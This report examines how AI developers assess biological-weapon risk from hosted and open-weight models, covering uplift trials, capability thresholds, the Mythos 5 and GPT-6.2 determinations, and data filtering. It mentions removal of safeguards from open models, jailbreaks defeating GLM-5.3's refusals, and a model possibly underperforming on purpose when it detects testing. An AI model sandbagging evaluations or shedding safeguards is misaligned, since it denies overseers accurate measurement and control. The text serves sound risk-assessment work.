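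Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they answer badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but it doesn't measure uplift, because a beginner might ignore the better advice, or follow it and still fail in the laboratory. The trials of 2026 models published so far, including those for Claude Mythos 5, have tested plans and other written work, and no laboratory trial of a 2026 model seems to exist yet.

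The METR article recommends a large laboratory trial about every six months, with cheaper tests for the models released in between. Finding staff who can run such a trial is harder than paying for it. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to prepare and carry out. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million to build one well-known set of biology questions, and adding another model to a trial costs little once people are in the laboratory.

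This schedule suits hosted models better than open weights, because the developer of a hosted model can still tighten its safeguards after a worrying result. The article acknowledges that its proposal depends on release decisions being at least partly reversible, so a developer planning to publish weights has a much stronger reason to wait for the laboratory results.

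## Judging whether a model has crossed a biological danger threshold

After testing a model, a developer has to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold and so needs the stronger safeguards promised for that level. The thresholds describe what people could do with the model in the real world. No test measures this directly, so somebody has to interpret the scores. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

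### The thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. With such a model, a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

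OpenAI also has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" that enables them to create biological or chemical threats, according to a definition quoted by the technology site BGR. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could use connected equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a single level for these weapons, which a model reaches if it gives people with low to moderate resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

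CB-1 and High are similar, but CB-2 and Critical differ. CB-2 depends on whether the model can substitute for a top specialist, while Critical can depend on what an expert achieves with the model's help. A model that helped an excellent virologist overcome one last obstacle, but was little use to anyone else, might meet OpenAI's definition of Critical but not Anthropic's definition of CB-2.

None of these definitions quantifies words such as "significantly" or "meaningful", so two careful people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

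### Failing to rule out danger

If testing shows that a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the model is dangerous. If evaluators find no such ability but cannot test everything relevant, they have not established whether the model is dangerous or safe, and the developer still has to decide whether to restrict its release.

AI companies have often been in the council's position, and for known weapons they have usually chosen caution. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower of its danger levels at the time, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk. OpenAI said it had applied the rating as a precaution, without "definitive evidence"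 that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned the same way about hacking in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a new model.

A High rating can therefore mean either that a company has found a danger or that it has been unable to rule one out. News reports tend to leave out this distinction.

Caution makes sense when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that restricting a harmless model does 1 unit of harm, by delaying research and annoying customers, and that releasing a dangerous one without restrictions does 100. If the restrictions work, they are justified whenever the model has more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Nobody knows the real figures, but a pandemic would be so much worse than a blocked question that a developer doesn't need proof of danger before restricting a model.

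Anthropic applies this rule to CB-1 and assumes that its strongest models have crossed that threshold unless there is compelling evidence otherwise. For CB-2, it made no such assumption and weighed the evidence on both sides, which was closely balanced in June 2026.

### Evidence that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2

In most of the exercises with people, Anthropic used an earlier version of Claude Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

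The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the problem, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

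Each team had 16 hours. No team did the exercise without the model, so the speed-up was estimated, not measured. The independent experts who graded the plans estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. That is about 36 times as long as the teams had, if 16 hours is two working days. Nobody checked whether specialists would normally do better than generalists at this task.

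Anthropic thought the result suggested that the model could let generalists replace world-leading specialists on at least some tasks. The evidence is weak because there were only three teams on each side. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five. In a simple model where a specialist team has a two-in-three chance of beating any given generalist team, generalists would still take the top two places about one time in twelve, so specialists could easily have a moderate advantage despite this result.

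Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5 called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. A panel from the consulting firm Deloitte rated it above Claude Mythos Preview. In a trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists using the model got significantly more help than three using only the internet.

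Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, provided two automated tests based on unpublished data, so Mythos 5 could not have learned the answers in training. In one, the model had to use measurements of some genetic sequences to predict those of others and to design new sequences that would score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people since 2018, drawn from the strongest candidates in the American job market for this work. On average, Mythos 5 did better than three quarters of them at design and better than 90% at prediction. One of its eight design attempts beat everyone in the group.

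In the other test, models predicted how small changes would affect a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Several earlier models did worse when Anthropic also gave them easy-to-misapply data on a related virus. Mythos 5 did about as well with these data as without them, which Anthropic saw as a sign of better scientific judgement.

### Evidence against, and the verdict

Mythos 5 was much weaker at original thinking. In the exercises, it reliably combined and extended published ideas but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. When it did go beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to separate its promising ideas from its guesses, so it had not replaced experts.

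The model's judgement was also poor. It tended to accept a user's plan as given and sometimes continued with plans containing mistakes it had already identified. Its own first plans were too optimistic and did not account for how failures add up over a long project.

In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a heavy user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high help from the model at most stages, and the least help with obtaining materials and producing a weapon. Reviewers found critical gaps in all five plans.

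Some of Mythos 5's weaknesses may be easy to fix. Anthropic expected better prompts and software around the model to reduce invented citations and forgotten instructions. A patient attacker could make some of these improvements too. Anthropic based its verdict mainly on the model's weak ideas and poor judgement, which seem harder to fix from outside.

The company treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1 but concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

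This verdict depends heavily on how Anthropic defines CB-2. The company thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success. It also thought the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. Mythos 5 stayed below the threshold because it could not replace most kinds of top expertise. If Anthropic had defined CB-2 by how much a model improves an expert team's chances, it might well have reached the opposite verdict.

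Anthropic strengthened its safeguards anyway. It later explained that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, on top of the protections it uses for CB-1. It judged the remaining risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model. It also admitted that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the unfiltered model, for instance by stealing the weights, which a filter on users' questions does not protect against.

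### Scores that no longer separate models

For CB-1, Anthropic also looks at automated virology tests, but these now barely distinguish between its models. In September Anthropic updated the software that runs one of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, and published some scores from both versions.

| Model | Older version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | – |
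| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% |

Opus 5 scores three points higher than Mythos 5 on the older version of the test and four points lower on the updated one. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful. All six models score more than twice the experts' average of 22%. The test cannot show how much more dangerous one model is than another.

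Anthropic's longer virology tasks have a similar problem. The company considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one of the two tasks but 0.77 on the other, where Opus 4.7, a weaker model, had scored 0.82. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 lost marks on that task by writing shorter answers and leaving out small steps, and did not conclude that the newer model knew less.

Because of results like these, Anthropic relies more on exercises with people than on the automated scores. These exercises avoid the ceiling, but they make the verdict depend on the opinions of a few experts.

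### Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, which showed modest gains in ability. The company repeated the plant disease exercise with five teams, two led by specialists and three by generalists. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell specialist plans from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

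Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details, including a drawback the model had not pointed out to combining several kinds of resistance. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

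The two groups swapped places between June and September, even though the newer model was slightly more capable. With so few teams, the swap was probably due to chance. The small gap between specialists and generalists both times is more informative.

Experts also rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, comparing it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The chemists' median was therefore 3, but it would have been 0 if either of the other two had also given a 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

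Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found. Misreported findings may be more dangerous for a beginner than invented citations, because anyone can check whether a paper exists, but noticing that a summary is wrong takes some knowledge of the field. The model also presented guesses as firm figures and made plans that ignored limits on staff and laboratory space.

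Anthropic suspected that some of these faults were worse in the safeguard-free version its experts tested than in the finished model, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. If the finished model is better at science, someone who got past its safeguards could do more with it than the exercises showed.

### Objections to the determination

MCNAIR agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.1 but thought this kind of assessment would be too shallow for more powerful models. It pointed out that the verdict depended mostly on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts. Such exercises are also slow, and models are improving quickly. MCNAIR was concerned that Anthropic had not introduced any new automated tests for CB-2 since late May.

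It also suspected that Dyno's sequence task underestimated the model. People could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours for running programs and an allowance of a million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50. MCNAIR thinks scientists in this field earn $150 to $250 an hour, which would make the people's time worth $300 to $750. It estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources overall.

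Anthropic's own results give this objection some support. In a second version of the task, Anthropic gave models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The earlier attempts may have helped more than the extra time did, so the improvement does not show how much the smaller allowance limited the model. But it suggests that a determined user could get better results from the model than the standard score implies.

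MCNAIR's most serious objection was that Anthropic had not asked any outside body to assess the biological risk before release, although METR had tested the model's ability to do AI research. Outside experts graded the plant disease exercise, but Anthropic set the threshold, chose the tests and announced the result for a product it wanted to sell. Even an honest company in that position may interpret doubtful evidence in its own favour.

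A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes since the previous report. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, since developers wrote the early ones before anyone had seen models this capable. But outsiders can trust a finding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold only if they can see what the threshold was before and why it changed.

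Anthropic restricted biology on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 more tightly than on its weaker models, although it had decided that neither Fable model had crossed CB-2. This does not suggest that it was looking for an excuse to release a dangerous product. The concern is more about what happens when competition gets fiercer, or when a less careful company makes the same judgement.

MCNAIR recommended that an outside assessor see all the unpublished data, question the company and publish a conclusion. SecureBio has done something similar for a recent Anthropic risk report. Anthropic does not appear to have replied to MCNAIR publicly.

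### Designs that nobody can test

Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs its model produced would work. Even an outside assessor with full access would face the same problem. Experts can only judge whether a design looks sound, and they may mistake a flawed design for a working one or the reverse.

About 95% of the bacterial viruses designed with AI at Stanford and the Arc Institute did not work. A reviewer who had approved every design on paper would have been wrong about those, and a stricter reviewer might have rejected some of the few that worked.

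Judging a model's weapons plans without testing them makes verdicts less certain, but it doesn't make models look consistently safer or more dangerous than they are, because experts may be impressed by a worthless plan or see a flaw in one that would succeed. Developers could learn more by testing harmless substitutes. For example, they could ask experts to rate a model's designs for useful proteins, then have a laboratory make the proteins and see whether the highly rated ones worked more often. Success with harmless designs might not carry over to weapons, but the comparison would at least show how far to trust the experts' ratings.

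### The models of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are again one model in two forms, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the less restricted form.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and rated it High for biology and Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biological tests for High and Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly overall on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he is not confident that it doesn't.

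One of his reasons for doubt is that a model might underperform on purpose. OpenAI saw more signs that this model could tell when it was being tested than it had seen with GPT-6 Astra. If a model recognises a test of dangerous abilities and holds back, its low score doesn't measure what it can do. A slight fall in scores is poor evidence that this happened, since scores also vary for other reasons. But the possibility is still a reason to distrust a conclusion that depends on a model having failed a test.

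OpenAI also tested whether its model could come up with original ideas, an ability Anthropic had found lacking in Mythos. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that two leading pandemic scientists tried to get information about existing and new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They found "weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". But OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. The Critical threshold partly concerns what an expert could do with the model, and an expert would ask much better questions.

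A model can also reach Critical by working without people. In another trial, Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra run a simulated laboratory on its own, with harmless organisms and tasks that would take several weeks in reality. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning, so the trial cannot yet count for or against a Critical rating. Deciding this in advance would also make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result.

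OpenAI has begun using unpublished results to get around saturated tests. Turner describes a test, based on 21 private results from seven academics, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The model cannot have seen the answers in training, but 21 results are too few to detect a small improvement.

GPT-6.2 Astra also had the outside biological testing that MCNAIR had found missing for Mythos 5.1. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. SecureBio tested versions with and without safeguards. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, and did just as well on a new edition that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts. The model improved modestly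 on a test about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

SecureBio also asked the model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and some of its versions outperformed the originals. An agent that can do this could give users a design tool they would not know how to build.

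SecureBio had less than three weeks to test the model, and OpenAI sent it revised versions partway through. SecureBio chose its own methods, which makes its results more independent than a developer's own tests. It measured what the model knew, what it could do alone and what it refused, but did not run a trial of how much the model helped people. OpenAI still had to judge whether those abilities reached the Critical threshold.

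## Assessing a model whose weights will be published

OpenAI hosts GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can still step in if the model proves more dangerous than it appeared in testing. A developer loses that option once it publishes a model's weights, so its assessment has to cover whatever people might later do with the model, including things the developer would never allow on its own servers.

### What publication changes

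In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, and the larger one needs a single powerful AI chip. When someone runs either model at home, OpenAI has no account to ban and no logs to read. If OpenAI deleted its download page, existing copies would still work.

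Others can also remove the safeguards trained into a published model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit that found over 8,600 open models with modified safeguards in public repositories. *Guardrails Under Test*, a CTC at West Point commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, reports that such models had almost no guardrails left. Özcan and colleagues say that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for ordinary work.

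A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to what people could do with it after publication. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends judging an open model by the harm it could do after someone deliberately retrains it for misuse.

The assessor also must allow for tools that do not exist yet. Weights published in 2025 will still be available in 2030, when people may connect them to better search engines, agent software or biological design tools. By then a newer open model will probably be more useful to an attacker, which limits how much the old one matters. But nobody can test those combinations in advance or add safeguards afterwards, so a developer needs a wider margin of safety for a published model than for the same model kept on its own servers.

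### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined user could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training private copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests and to do as well as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system, so they could probably do more than most real attackers.

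The ordinary model scored about zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The altered copy scored above the expert baseline of 20%. A developer who had tested only the version it meant to publish would therefore have learned almost nothing about the risk.

The copy did less well on practical problems. It could not match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at this weakness. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio ran four more tests. The copy scored about as well as o3 on these on average, but SecureBio judged it less reliable and less thorough overall.

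OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold for biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered copy was also below High, and OpenAI released the model. That conclusion is only as reliable as the o3 rating. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had rated ChatGPT Agent High as a precaution, so the company was already unsure whether its strongest models reached the threshold.

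### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would give people more biological capability than the models they could already download. At first it mainly compared the altered copy with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, and SecureBio found that the copy scored three to five points higher. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the work, and at least one open model now came close to the altered copy on most of the tests. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

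OpenAI had not retrained the other models for misuse or given them the same tools as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what a determined user could do with them. This made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. But gpt-oss came to look safer during the test, even though it hadn't changed, because other companies had published stronger models. A developer who finds that its model adds too much risk could therefore get a more favorable result by repeating the comparison a month later.

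METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang commented on the method as outside reviewers before release. They saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added a test based on laboratory procedures that are not available online, and explained more clearly what it assumed about attackers with few resources. The review was a real check on the method, but OpenAI still chose which advice to follow and made the release decision itself.

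Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the danger. Their training material was fairly small and did not cover every relevant skill, and their software for running the model was simple. Someone with more resources might also restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. The differences between some models were also small enough to be noise.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

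Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained several terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones.

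The filtered models had much less knowledge of topics related to biological threats but did no worse on tests of general ability. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,000 books, largely failed to give them that knowledge. Safeguards added to other models after training stopped working with less than a tenth as much text.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The larger drawback may be that the model becomes less useful to legitimate users, such as doctors and vaccine researchers. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, and a list that includes words such as "pathogen" will also catch plenty of ordinary medical text. A test of general ability would not necessarily detect any loss of usefulness to these users.

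A serious weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, which many AI assistants now have. Filtering therefore protects best against misuse of information that is hard to find. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood the study's strongest attacks.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to leading models. The models in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them only until they could correctly answer about half the questions on a four-option biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the other biology in its training data.

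OpenAI had less success with filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without halving that text. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the filter's effect. Still, half as many biology papers would probably contain most of the same facts, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove the whole subject.

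A developer has to decide what to leave out of a model before it has one to test. If tests then reveal a dangerous ability, removing it would be much cheaper than training a new model, but there seems to be no reliable way to do so. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a search for a method that would work on a finished model, survive deliberate tampering and leave useful skills intact. The researchers used harmless skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and no method they tested met all three requirements. For now, the developer has to train a new model, keep the existing one on its own servers, or publish it and accept the risk.

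### Viral data and sexual images

Choosing the training data matters even more for biological design tools, because they cannot refuse a request. Leaving human viruses out of the data did not stop the team at Stanford and the Arc Institute from designing working viruses that infect bacteria. The exclusion would hinder someone who wanted help with a treatment for a human virus more, because the model lacks that knowledge. Others may also be able to undo part of the exclusion.

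For image models, the equivalent is to remove sexual pictures before training, so that the model does not learn to draw naked bodies. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Users complained about the results, and the company loosened the filter in the next version a few weeks later.

This kind of filtering is probably less effective against harassment than against biological attacks. Sexual images are easy to find, and anyone can see whether a fake looks convincing, while a beginner cannot easily tell good virology from bad. Once one person has taught an open image model what its developer left out, thousands of others can download the result, as happened with the add-ons depicting real people on Civitai. Filtering can still stop people who use the model as published, and many casual abusers may not look for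 anything else. Removing pictures of celebrities would do little to protect victims who aren't public figures, because the abuser can supply the photograph.

### The strongest open models of 2026

The Singapore Consensus puts open models only several months behind the best hosted ones. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers do not appear to have published results from their own biological testing of the 2026 models. The most detailed public figures come from an American competitor, Reflection AI, which announced its first open model, Beam, in November. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models, eight of them Chinese, on tests developed by SecureBio. The table shows how Beam and the best model on each test compared with human experts.

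| Test | Experts | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, questions without images | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

The expert figures for molecular biology and human pathogens are rough, since each expert answered questions suited to their speciality. But the gaps are large, and even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on human pathogens. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Claude Mythos Preview on virology, although the two scores may not be directly comparable because Reflection AI left out the questions with images. These results make it hard to argue that open models know too little biology to matter.

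The models differed much more in what they refused. *BioTIER* (2026) introduced a test that separates requests with catastrophic potential from dual-use research and harmless questions. Reflection AI used it to test each model on 398 high-risk requests and 144 harmless ones. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten, including all eight Chinese models, refused more than 35.9%. All 13 models answered at least 97% of the harmless questions, so the stricter models were barely less useful on this test.

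The graders were three of the models being compared, so small differences in score call for some caution. More importantly, the scores apply only to unaltered models. A refusal may stop a person who downloads a model and asks it a dangerous question on impulse, but it will not stop someone willing to look for a modified copy.

### A trial with 20 people

Reflection AI also compared how much Beam and Kimi K3 helped beginners. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten using each model, had five hours to write a plan for recreating a known pandemic virus. They did no laboratory work, and an expert graded the plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

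Almost all of that difference came from one person, who scored 56 with Kimi K3. Without that person, the Kimi group's average would have been about 1.1. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero.

The trial was too limited to support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gave novices material help. Everyone had an AI model, so the trial could not measure uplift over the internet alone. With ten people in each group, it could also easily have missed a model that greatly helps one user in twenty. Such users matter because a single capable attacker could do enormous harm even if everyone else fails. The one high score may have been luck, but it was a good reason to run a larger trial.

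Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning it saw no material increase in the threat compared with similar open models. OpenAI reported biological tests of a copy of gpt-oss retrained for misuse, but Reflection AI does not report such tests for Beam. It filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the training data, which may make the model a little less useful to harassers, but it put off filters tailored to particular harms until future models.

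Meta reasoned in a similar way about its Code World Model, an open model for programming. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the model did no better in biology than comparable open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had defended gpt-oss partly by pointing to Chinese models, and Meta then cited gpt-oss in defending its own release. Wallace and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open models past a danger threshold. They therefore advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the amount each release adds.

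### Outside testing before the weights come out

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly done this before. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, so the training to reject malicious tasks would be the only one of these safeguards left.

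Those refusals seem to have been easy to bypass, at least for hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, and did not test biology. Their finding is still consistent with Reflection AI's, since GLM-5.3 was among the models that refused few dangerous biology requests.

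Weak public testing also occurs outside China. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Meta published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that the methods for evaluating misuse are immature and that developers often do not explain how they ran their tests.

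Governments have begun to test some open models before the weights are published, but the published work has concentrated on hacking. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government testing bodies, covers the model's hacking abilities but not biology. Eleven days is long enough to run a set of biology quizzes and perhaps a small planning trial. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, in which the participants' work alone took eight weeks, would have ended long after anyone could download the model.

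## Comparing the risk with existing tools and defences

Some models that anyone can download already beat human experts on written biology tests. The developer of a similar model could therefore argue that publishing it would give an attacker nothing new. Checking this argument means working out what people can already do, what defences already limit them, and how much one more model would change either.

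Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues proposed a way to compare the risk with existing tools and defences in February 2024, in the paper that Stanford HAI summarised. They adapted it from computer security methods and designed it for open models, though most of it also works for hosted ones.

### Six steps

The assessor first identifies who would do the harm, with what resources, and how. For intimate images, Kapoor and colleagues describe individuals and online groups who target both people they know and public figures. For biological weapons, the assessor needs to describe at least two threats, because a beginner copying a known weapon would need different help from a state-backed team designing a new one.

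The second step is to describe the risk that would exist without open models. People faked sexual images with Photoshop long before AI could make them, and users of one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. In biology, the existing risk comes from a few terrorist groups, whose attempts have mostly failed, and from state weapons programmes that began before chatbots existed.

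Existing defences affect how much a new tool matters. A good email filter catches many scams whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes scams may add little risk. Platforms can take down intimate images, and a non-profit service called StopNCII helps them remove the same image from several sites. In biology, some companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying.

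The assessor then looks for evidence that the model adds risk. How much it adds depends on what the assessor compares the release with. Publishing a model's weights may look risky compared with keeping the model private, but much less so compared with offering it through a poorly guarded website. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, and recommend checking how well its safeguards work.

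The fifth step is to ask how easily people could build new defences. For intimate images, the paper suggests that the spread of the models will be hard to stop, since many run on a phone or laptop. It suggests there is more hope of removing the pictures and the add-ons that people make to depict a particular person.

Finally, the assessor states the assumptions behind the result. For instance, the analysis of intimate images assumes that people will keep misusing models already in circulation even if future models have excellent safeguards. An assessor of biological risk would have to state how much the assessment depends on attackers lacking laboratory skill, and how long it assumes they will lack it.

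Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies against these steps, one for each type of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The biology study, from MIT in October 2023, described a threat and dealt at least partly with existing defences, but did not cover the other four steps. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study may still be sound. However, it cannot show by itself that open models add to the risk.

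The framework also has limits, which its designers acknowledge. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, so it cannot determine whether a release is justified. It covers only threats that someone has already thought of.

### What the evidence since 2024 changes

In 2024 the paper found clear harm from open image models that users had retrained to depict specific people, and the model variants on Civitai have since added to the evidence.

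The 2024 analysis noted that developers of hosted image models could enforce rules against sexual images, but xAI was slow to do so with Grok. An open image model released now therefore adds less to what a casual abuser can already do than the analysis implied.

Open models still make abusers harder to catch. Mike Masnick reports in Techdirt that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them. Someone who runs an open model at home leaves no record with a company that could report them. The added risk from a new open image model now probably comes more from the privacy it gives users and the permanence of its release than from what it can draw.

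For biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited the RAND and OpenAI trials of January 2024, which found no significant advantage for people with AI. They added that information might not be a major barrier, and that intervening at a later stage might be more effective. Later trials provide good evidence that AI gives beginners useful biological information, but not that this information enables them to build a working weapon.

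Before publishing weights, a developer needs to know how people do with the new open model compared with the best one already available. Even the newer studies mostly compare people who have AI, mainly hosted models, with people who don't. Reflection AI's trial of Beam and Kimi K3 came closest to the comparison developers need but was too small to be reliable, so they mostly have to infer the difference from quiz scores.

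### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. Some laboratories have a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site. Screening means checking the sequence for signs of a dangerous germ or toxin and verifying the customer's identity.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key point at which to intercept misuse, because it turns a computer design into physical material. Screening also works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any, so it is one of the few defences that a developer cannot weaken by publishing weights.

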